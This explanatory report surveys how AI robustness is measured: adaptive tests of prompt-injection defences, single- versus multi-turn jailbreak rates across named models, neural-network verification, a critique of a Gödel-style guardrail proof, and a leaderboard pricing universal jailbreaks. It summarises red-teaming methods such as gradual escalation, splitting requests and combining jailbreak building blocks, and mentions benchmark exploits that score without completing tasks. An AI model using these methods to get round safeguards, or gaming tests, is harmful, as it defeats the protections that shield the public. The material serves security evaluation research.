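In the contest, a crowd of people found more weaknesses than the search program, but the typical contestant may not have been better than the program. People and the program attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people may have tried a given scenario, and the program had only one run at each. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

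### Defences tested adaptively since

Later studies have had mixed results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for AI agents that operate websites. The attacker knew how each defence worked but couldn't see the numbers inside it, and could use feedback from up to ten rounds of attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's final action, such as downloading a file. The average success rate was 91.87% across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 set-ups for agents that also receive information from the page's code.

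Defences outside the model, where an ordinary program checks every action the model proposes against fixed rules, may hold up better. The program might block all payments to new accounts, whatever the model has read. An attacker who manipulates the model still has to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the system plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. They did so because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks, and that a fair test would need scenarios where the right action depends on what the system reads.

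Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a list of permissions. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack on the defended system succeeded 2.6% of the time. The lower rate suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, because an attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the fixed attacks and so should succeed at least as often. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten attack template and a small model, and describe the result as one small-scale data point.

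*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares two defences in one system. The system's developers proved that the first prevents untrusted text from authorising an action, and no adaptive attacker got past it in their 30 scenarios. The second defence, which has no such proof, stopped 94% of fixed attacks and did modestly worse against adaptive ones, which sometimes changed the task or format of an answer, for example by turning it into a haiku. The developers ran these tests themselves, so an independent attacker might do better against the second defence.

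A test described as "adaptive" can still be easy. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a layered defence for systems that look up documents before answering, and describes its own attacker as "adaptive but minimal". The attacker needed little more than a description of how the defence worked, yet the defence did considerably worse than the non-adaptive results suggested.

Some developers now publish results from adaptive testing. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 under prompt injection in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The actual rate rose more slowly, probably because some attack goals were much harder to achieve than others.

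### How fixed tests age

A fixed test becomes less informative after publication, even if nobody cheats. The attacks in it worked against some model when their inventors published them. Developers then train new models on those attacks or similar ones, so these attacks succeed less often whether or not the new models resist other attacks.

Nasr and colleagues report that existing defences quickly beat the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, and that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They attribute this to overfitting, which means that a model has learned particular examples rather than the general pattern. In most tasks an overfitted model is still of some use because many future cases resemble the old ones, but an attacker can deliberately choose cases that don't.

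A tester could detect this by writing new attacks and running them on both the old and new models. Suppose the success rate on a list of 100 old attacks falls from 60% on last year's model to 5% on this year's. If 100 new attacks succeed 55% of the time on the old model and 50% on the new one, most of the improvement was specific to the list. If the rates are 55% and 8%, the new model really is harder to attack in these ways. Without the old model's rate for comparison, a low rate on the new model might only mean that the new attacks were weak.

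This check requires last year's model to be available, and often it isn't. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that companies update many influential models without announcing it, so researchers may not know which version they are testing. The company may also change the filters around the model. If an attack succeeds in March and fails in June, the model may have become more robust, or the company may have blocked that one attack. Rando and colleagues argue that such changes make meaningful comparison nearly impossible, although they don't measure how often the changes happen. Companies could reduce the problem by keeping dated versions available to testers and recording every change to the filters.

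Old tests are still useful because a system that fails them has a known weakness, and rerunning them after each update can reveal that an old fault has returned. But passing them only shows that the system meets a minimum standard.

### Single messages and conversations

An attacker can adapt without knowing anything about the system's design. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, build up to it gradually or ask for it in pieces. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026), compared 15 closed models under single-turn attacks, which use one message, and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker responds to the model's answers. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in buyers taking these weaknesses seriously.

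The two tests gave very different pictures of some models:

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

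Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off looked equally vulnerable to single-message attacks, but of all 15 models, Nova 2 Lite was the least vulnerable to multi-turn attacks and Grok was the most. A buyer choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would pick GPT-5.4 based on the single-turn test but Nova 2 Lite based on the multi-turn test.

The report doesn't establish why all three Amazon models did better when the attacker could continue the conversation. The single-turn test used templates such as impersonation and paraphrase, while the multi-turn test used strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. The models may have been unusually weak against some of the templates. A real attacker can use either approach, so the 8% for Nova 2 Lite is not an upper limit on its risk.

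The two Grok rows are for the same model and differ only in whether reasoning is turned on. With reasoning, the model works through a problem before answering, and this cut the multi-turn rate by 45 percentage points. A published rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" would therefore mean little without the setting. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes the more vulnerable setting as the default, though Cisco's report does not.

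The large gaps are more reliable than the small ones. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts but only about 466 multi-turn attacks, which came from roughly 97 conversations. Attacks within one conversation probably aren't independent, so the margins of error are likely wider than the report's formula gives. Eight models had multi-turn rates between 8% and 16%, and their order could easily change if the test were repeated.

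Conley and Chang also took the success labels from Cisco's existing test records without rechecking them. They chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, so the results don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. They tested the models without the extra filters many products have. Chang told Help Net Security that filters reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

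Rando and colleagues argue that testing has become harder since researchers moved from image classifiers to language models. One reason is that researchers have no agreed definition of harm, so an answer counts as harmful if a judge, usually another language model, classifies it that way. A defence with a filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. Prompt injection is easier to score because testers can check whether the assistant followed the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email.

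Any input to a language model can also count as an attack, because a harmful answer is wrong whatever the user typed. Some studies let the attacker retrain the model too. But counting every input means including requests to repeat a harmful passage the user just supplied, which reveal no new weakness. Researchers have no standard rule for excluding such cases.

Automated search is also weaker for text than for images. For images, programs find worst cases better than people do, so a failed search is useful evidence of robustness. For text, Rando and colleagues describe automated search as extremely inefficient and note that people often find the best attacks. The tests of the 12 defences support a milder claim. Automated methods broke most of the defences, but one automated run found less than the crowd of human attackers did. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Nicholas Carlini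 and Florian Tramèr worked on both.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several more optimistic views. One is that the work looks harder only because researchers have moved from artificial problems to real ones. Tiny changes to pixels were always a stand-in for real threats. This may well be right, but it doesn't make the results easier to measure.

Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a chatbot never needs to explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others. A developer could therefore try to block the explanation in every context. However, an attacker can split the request into questions that each look harmless, and a rule that blocked all of those would also block ordinary chemistry questions.

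Some researchers and companies think it may be enough to make failures rare by adding layers of protection and keeping the details of those layers private. Rando and colleagues accept that this approach has protected users, but object that outsiders can't properly test a complicated, secret system, so serious weaknesses may go unnoticed.

The last view is that progress is already happening, because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that this may generally be true in the average case, but say that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack. How much the worst case matters depends on the harm. Making successful attacks ten times rarer prevents most of the damage if attackers want insults or spam, but a single success could be enough if they want instructions for a weapon.

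Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems with exact rules for scientific work. One possible example they mention is jailbreaks in which the attacker may only add a fixed-length passage before the request. Researchers could then compare defences under the same conditions and see whether they improve over time, as they did for defences against small changes to images. A defence that did well would still need separate tests against attackers who ignore the limit.

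## Is there a proof that no complete measure can exist?

Attackers easily beat fixed tests, but this may only mean that nobody has built a good enough test yet. Some researchers argue that nobody can build a *complete measure*, a procedure that correctly determines how well any AI system would withstand every input and every attacker.

Arguments that no complete measure can exist come from the study of how long computations take, from mathematical logic and from security engineering. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) combines several of these arguments into one, and describes safety guarantees for powerful AI as "geometrically unreachable, computationally unverifiable, statistically unlearnable" and more. But a problem that takes too long to solve may still have a solution, and engineers may yet learn to measure a quantity they can't measure now.

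### Why verification is hard

*Verifying* a network means proving that it has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For the sign reader, the property might be that a certain photograph keeps the label "stop" under any change that moves no colour value by more than 8/255. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind of unit.

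A problem is *NP-complete* if a proposed solution is easy to check and a method that always solved the problem quickly would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

Each ReLU adds up the values it receives from the previous layer, with a weight on each, and then applies the function

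$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

If the sum is positive, the unit is *active* and passes it on unchanged, and if the sum is negative, the unit is *inactive* and outputs zero. Once a verifier knows which units are active, the network reduces to weighted sums, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input violates the property. But different inputs activate different units, and $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive states, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

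A large number of combinations doesn't by itself make a problem hard, because a clever method might skip nearly all of them. Suppose a tiny network has two units, one receiving $x$ and the other $-x$. Each input is either positive or not, which gives four combinations, but $x$ and $-x$ can't both be positive, and they are both zero only at $x = 0$. A verifier that uses this has only two cases to check.

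The deeper reason for the hardness is that ReLUs can imitate logic. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, the formula

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

gives 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "or". Someone can combine pieces like this into a network that produces a particular output only if a long logic puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and such puzzles are NP-complete.

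### What verifiers can handle

The result is about the worst case among all possible networks, and the networks that engineers want to verify may be easier. Katz and colleagues built a verifier, Reluplex, that lets units break the ReLU rule and then repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when it has to. In their experiments, many units never needed a split, which made the search at least ten times smaller.

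Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

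Researchers have since run verifiers on much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of a yearly contest, in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. The table gives the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) for some of the networks.

| Networks in the contest | Parameters | Numbers in each input |
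|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

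The table lists the sizes of the networks that the entrants had to attempt. A tool that runs out of time scores zero on that problem, so a network can appear in the table even if no one verified all of its properties. Size is also only part of the difficulty. The largest image generator has 68 million parameters but just five input numbers, and some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel change.

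The transformers are the most relevant to chatbots, because language models have the same basic design. These transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The permitted change was 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for robust accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from the earlier jailbreak tests is about 170,000 times larger than the bigger of the two transformers.

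A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. The contest awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, deducts 150 for a wrong answer, and includes some problems only to test the verifiers.

Verification is still possible despite NP-completeness. A verifier may answer "unknown" for some images and still prove the property for the rest. It may also compute a looser bound, such as a certified bound, which takes less time. With unlimited time, the exact answer can always be computed. Kaulen and colleagues include a description of one entrant, PyRAT, whose developers say it always reaches a true-or-false answer for ReLU networks if it runs for long enough.

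For chatbots, defining the property to verify is a bigger obstacle than the computation. Katz and colleagues could write "clear of conflict" as a condition on a few output numbers, but nobody knows how to write "never gives useful help with a weapon" in that form, so even a much faster verifier couldn't check it.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Logic offers a different kind of limit, which more computing time wouldn't remove. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a program could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to extend this theorem to the *guardrails* that stop AI systems from answering forbidden requests, such as filters, policies and safety training. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, and *IEEE Security and Privacy* published his paper in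 May 2026. In NIST's announcement, he says the proof shows there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The proof starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner has a policy $\Pi$, and $\Gamma_\Pi$ is the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". Vassilev argues that this set is infinite, because someone can always put a harmless sentence in front of a forbidden prompt to make a longer one. The guardrails act as a *checker*, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

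The theorem says that for any checker, there is a true statement that it will never accept, whatever proof it receives. The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Pick a large number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since $\Gamma_\Pi$ is infinite, the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
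3. Now write a search program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt $x$, and then outputs $x$.
4. The search program is short. It has a fixed part, plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down $n$. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that no program of up to a million bits can output. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the checker never accepts the statement for any prompt.

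From this Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs and has nothing to do with harm. A guardrail that blocks every prompt containing the word "explosive" can check for the word without ever making a mistake. For some long, patternless prompts containing "explosive", nobody can prove that only a long program could output them, but the guardrail can still block them.

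The proof also uses the wrong prompts. Every $x$ comes from $\Gamma_\Pi$, the set of prompts that the policy already blocks, but a jailbreak is a prompt that gets through. The five steps don't produce such a prompt or show that one exists.

Vassilev's conclusion can't follow from the theorem, because the theorem holds for a system that refuses everything and the conclusion doesn't. Such a system's set of blocked prompts contains every possible prompt, so it is infinite and the theorem applies. There are therefore true statements about those prompts that the system's checker can't prove. But no prompt can jailbreak the system, because it never answers.

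Vassilev could reply that such a system is useless and that his definition of alignment excludes it, since an aligned system must process acceptable prompts as well as block unacceptable ones. He would be right about the definition, but the proof never uses the requirement to process acceptable prompts. A proof that did use it might establish a weaker, more believable result.

Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, suggests what such a proof would look like. Under the theorem, no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a policy forbids the system from passing on any program that would eventually delete a user's files. No guardrail can sort all programs correctly, but one that blocks every program it can't prove harmless would let nothing harmful through.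 It would also refuse some harmless programs. So for a policy like this, every guardrail must make at least one kind of error, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker can get a harmful program through.

Vassilev's informal argument for the same trade-off is more convincing than the theorem. He points out that human language is ambiguous. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the context may not show which. A guardrail that allows the question will sometimes help a thief, but blocking it will sometimes turn away a student, which is the error that over-refusal scores measure.

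### Systems with limits

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This limit makes the number of blocked prompts finite. If $n is large enough, programs of up to $n$ bits can print all of them, and the statement in step 1 is false for every one. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case, because no checker can prove a false statement. But the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't prove, and there isn't one in this case.

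The argument can still work for a smaller $n$, as long as the search program is shorter than $n$. But that program has to contain the checker, which can be very large. A guardrail that is a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) takes up only about 32 million bits, using Vassilev's figure of four characters per token, so no prompt of that length is complex enough for the contradiction to arise.

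*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) tries to cover finite hardware another way, using Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether some finite structure makes it true. Those structures can be of any size, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking one particular computer with a fixed amount of memory. Someone could in principle do that by going through all its possible states.

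Vassilev himself remarks, correctly, that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits into a modern system. But this is a practical limit on time and money, like the one that Katz and colleagues found, and it does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

### A bypass that exists and a bypass someone can find

Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of most current chatbots anyway, though the adaptive attacks on 12 published defences are better evidence for it than the theorem is. Even if it is true, very little follows from it about how secure a system is.

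A four-digit PIN and a password of 20 random letters and digits both have a "bypass", the correct code. An attacker needs at most 10,000 guesses to find the PIN, but the password has about $7 \times 10^{35}$ possibilities, far too many to guess. A proof that some code opens the lock applies to both, so a bank could not use it to decide that the password is safer.

Vassilev accepts this. He notes that his proof gives attackers no recipe for finding the prompts, and in the announcement he says the goal is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". According to NIST, he recommends constantly red teaming, updating guardrails whenever someone discovers a new attack, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. A company would have good reason to do all of this whether or not the theorem supports it.

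### The engineering argument

Security engineers have a more practical reason to doubt that anyone will find a complete measure. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a donor-funded research group that studies machine learning security, published *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), by Gary McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett. The paper compares AI security with the security of ordinary software in 1998. It argues from experience and doesn't offer a mathematical proof.

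Part of it is that security is an "emergent" property, one that belongs to a whole system rather than to any one component. For instance, the sign reader's model might resist every sticker, while a weak password on the maker's update server lets an outsider replace the model in every car. No test of the model would detect the weak password. McMahon adds that companies confuse being good at security tasks with being secure. A model that finds faults in other people's code may still be easy to jailbreak.

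*Beyond the Badness-ometer* (McGraw, 2006) discusses penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems. McGraw thought it worked well for networks, because engineers know how a network should look and can check each setting. For custom software, he called it a "badness-ometer", with a scale from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". A program that standard attacks can break is in deep trouble, but one that withstands them may be secure or may have faults the attacks missed. He also asked whether knowing two of the five ways to break into a system is good or bad news.

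Counting faults doesn't give a complete measure. InformIT's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Application Security Policies* points out that finding 10 faults in one program and 20 in another doesn't show how many remain in either.

BIML (2026) considers AI benchmarks even less reliable than penetration tests. Like other fixed tests, they become outdated, and they tend to measure narrow performance. BIML cites UC Berkeley research in which exploits gave nearly perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task.

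The term "badness-ometer" describes tests against attackers well, but it overstates the limits of other tests. If the sign reader labels 3,000 randomly chosen photographs without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on photographs from the same source is below about 0.1%. That is evidence that the reader works well on such photographs, though not that it would withstand an attacker.

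Even the number of remaining faults can sometimes be estimated. A manager can secretly plant 20 faults in a program before the testers start. If the testers find 15 of those, along with 30 genuine faults, they have probably found about three-quarters of the genuine faults too, which suggests a total of 40, with ten still to find. The estimate depends on the planted faults being about as hard to find as the genuine ones, which is difficult to arrange when attackers keep inventing new methods.

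### Measuring the process

With few good tests available, people in software security began studying how companies work. Penetration testing was followed by tools that examine code, then design reviews, and then studies of the whole development process. The best known of these studies is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw and two colleagues first published in 2009. In an early article on InformIT, its founders said they wanted to replace "the occult reading of pen testing entrails" with observation. They studied nine companies and recorded 110 security activities.

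The model has since grown to 128 activities across more than 100 firms, according to Black Duck's *AI Application Security*. Assessors interview a company's staff, gather evidence of which activities it carries out, and compare the company with its peers.

BIML thinks a similar move will "probably" work for AI, though it stresses that even this won't produce a security meter. BIML makes three main recommendations:

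- Use benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks, and never treat the scores as security ratings.
- Invest in process, starting by finding out which checks, applied to which parts of a machine learning system, reliably reduce risk.
- Make it a research priority to see what happens inside models, since probing them from outside isn't enough.

It also advises companies to control where their training data comes from and to check whether anyone has tampered with it, and describes this as the most concrete step available today.

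The obvious objection is that a good process is not itself evidence of a secure product. Two makers of sign readers might both review their designs, train their staff and hire red teams, and so get the same assessment, even though one product could fail in 5% of sticker attacks and the other in 60%. BSIMM is not presented as a way to detect such differences. According to Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Software Security Assessment Report*, every activity is in the model because several organisations perform it. This shows that the activity is common, but it could still be a waste of money.

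BIML partly concedes this in its second recommendation, which asks researchers to find out which activities reduce risk. Researchers can only do that by comparing outcomes, such as the number of break-ins or the success rate of new attacks, at companies that do and don't perform the activity. If no outcome measure were any good, nobody could show that one process was better than another. The case for process therefore depends on the kind of partial measurement that BIML seems to dismiss in its title.

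There is also a practical difficulty. Programmers reviewing ordinary software can often trace a fault to particular lines of code and correct them. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters instead of such lines, so some activities that worked for software have no direct equivalent. This is presumably why BIML wants research into the inside of models.

Process evidence is still useful because test scores are a poor guide to the future. A success rate describes only one version of a product under the attacks that testers tried. The vendor's ability to notice and respond quickly to the next attack depends on its staff and procedures. A careful buyer would ask for both kinds of evidence.

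### Room for partial measures

None of these arguments shows that useful partial measures are impossible. If NP-complete problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, no program can quickly give the exact answer for every network, but verifiers have already proved important facts about particular networks. Where a perfect guardrail is logically impossible, any guardrail must either let some harmful requests through or refuse some harmless ones, and testers can estimate how often it does each. Even *The Alignment Trap*, despite its sweeping conclusion, suggests limiting AI systems' capabilities to a level where verification remains feasible, which assumes such a level exists.

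A buyer of the sign reader can therefore reasonably ask for a proof that covers small changes to specified photographs, an error rate for snow, and an attack success rate under a stated threat model. No vendor can honestly guarantee that the system will withstand every attacker, but the vendor may be able to estimate how much time, skill and money a successful attack would take.

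## Can robustness be measured by what it costs to break a system?

A burglar with enough time and the right tools can open any safe, so buyers ask how long a safe would resist. AI systems can be judged the same way, because nobody knows how to make them unbreakable. Almost every chatbot can be jailbroken, but a beginner might jailbreak one in ten minutes, while an expert might need a week to jailbreak another. A system that can be jailbroken may still be secure enough in practice if breaking it takes more time or money than an attacker has, or more than the result is worth to them.

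Breaking an AI system takes money, time and skill, and attackers can often substitute one for another. Someone with little skill can buy thousands of automated attempts, while an expert may need only a few. A single price for breaking a system therefore applies to only one kind of attacker.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI launched a public ranking of AI models by how much it costs to jailbreak them. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that "every frontier AI model has a price to break". Timm, Struppek and colleagues describe the full method in their paper *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

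Researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some frame a harmful request in a particular way, and others add to it or change its format. Combining them gives over 100 million possible attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the test had three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on half of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others, and finally on three quarters of all 72 requests in that domain. An attack that passed the last round in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

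| Result | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The prices in the table are for random search, so an expert with the same tools would probably pay much less.

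Because attackers can switch models, the lowest price in the table matters most for the public. A company choosing a model for its own product cares more about the price for that model.

An attack only had to work in one domain to count, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biological requests on Grok 4.5, so the launch post overstates the result when it claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. The expert had found ten for biological requests on the previous version, Grok 4.3. The developer seems to have strengthened the defenses in that domain, but the expert found at least as many jailbreaks as before in the other four.

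### How the price is calculated

The $58 average is the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying it by 63 gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They assumed an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. The expected cost is

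$$\text{cost} = c \times \big[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\big] \times \frac{N}{W} \times r$$

$c$ is the average price of one query, $s$ is the share of attacks that pass the first test, $N$ is the number of attacks, $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, and $r$ is a correction for attacks that resemble each other. If a query costs $0.05 and 10% of attacks pass the first test, each attack takes 17.5 queries on average and costs about $0.88. If one attack in 50 passes both tests and $r$ is 1, the first universal jailbreak costs about $44.

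The correction $r$ is debatable. If ten attacks out of 1,000 work and all ten are variants of one idea, $r$ raises the cost because the model has one weakness rather than ten. But an attacker who tries the same 1,000 attacks in random order needs 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten are related. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of attacks.

These choices greatly affect the price. The launch post puts the price for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 at $24, while the formula gives $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the first test. The ranking of domains changes too. The launch post describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain, but under the formula it is the most expensive of the four that the attacks broke. The ranking of models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed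 by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one of those variations, requiring a jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests lowered the estimated cost, although a more reliable jailbreak ought to be harder to find. The cost fell because checking a jailbreak takes fewer queries at a higher threshold. By the paper's formula for the size of the second test, confirming a success rate of 75% takes 103 queries, while confirming 90% takes 25. Much of the estimated cost therefore comes from making sure that a jailbreak works, which a less careful attacker might skip.

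The cost of breaking a model also depends on what the developer charges for queries. A universal jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much to find on Gemini 3.1 Pro as on Grok 4.5, but took only 3.5 times as many attacks. The rest of the gap comes from the cost per attack, which was about $5.00 on Gemini and $3.70 on Grok. If a company doubled its prices, its model would look twice as robust without any change to its safeguards. Reporting the number of attacks alongside the dollar cost would avoid this problem.

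The price covers queries, but not the work of building the tools, the pay of the people who use them, or a real attacker's risk of attracting attention by sending hundreds of dangerous requests. The tests also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct, so an attacker might pay $58 for instructions that don't work. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without their tools, the figures are useful as a relative comparison but not as an absolute price.

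### What "none found" means

Neither search found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't mean that none exists. Suppose a share $p$ of all the possible attacks are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 independent random attacks all miss them is $(1-p)^{1000}$, by the same reasoning as the formula for repeated attempts. The largest $p$ that would still produce 1,000 misses at least 5% of the time is

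$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

The 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 0.3%. The shortcut for calculating this limit is the *rule of three*, which puts it at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ failures and no successes.

With 100 million possible attacks, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The limit is also much looser for any one way of framing a request. The random attacks included about 43 for each of the 23 main framings, and after 43 failures the limit is still nearly 7%.

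Most importantly, the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same building blocks, not to attacks that use a new idea. The rule of three also doesn't apply to the expert's 500 attacks, because they aren't a random sample. Their failure is still evidence of robustness, but nobody can turn it into a percentage.

The figure of $14,200 also comes from the rule of three. If a tester spends a sum of money and finds nothing, we can be 95% confident that the same sum would yield at most about three finds on average. The average cost of a find is then at least about a third of the sum, so a lower limit of $14,200 would correspond to about $42,600 of unsuccessful testing.

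Timm and colleagues interpret this as 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k". That goes too far, because the limit is on the *average* cost, and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. The next table shows the chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak with a given budget, assuming each dollar spent has the same independent chance of success.

| Budget | Grok 4.5 (average $58) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (average $278) | A model with an average of $14,200 |
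|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 82% | 30% | 0.7% |
| $1,000 | Almost 100% | 97% | 7% |
| $10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 51% |

A table like this is more useful than a single price. If 100 attackers have $1,000 each, a developer should expect about seven of them to succeed against the model in the last column.

The paper lists the same limit of $14,200 for every combination of model and domain where the search found nothing, including biological requests on Grok 4.5. That seems too high for Grok, because random search on it cost only about $3,700 across all five domains, and a third of that is about $1,200. The $14,200 looks like a common ceiling, so Grok's biological safeguards could be much cheaper to break than the paper suggests.

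Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of the real successes. If that rate holds for all requests, an attack must work on about 98% of them to reach a measured 75%, so the strict judge probably missed some universal jailbreaks that work on, say, 85%. Its miss rate on the strongest models is unknown, because the human-checked sample contained no real successes on the earlier Claude and GPT models and didn't include the newer ones.

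Timm and colleagues also left out *dynamic* attacks because of the expense. These are adaptive attacks in which a program repeatedly queries a model and adjusts the attack in response, and Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

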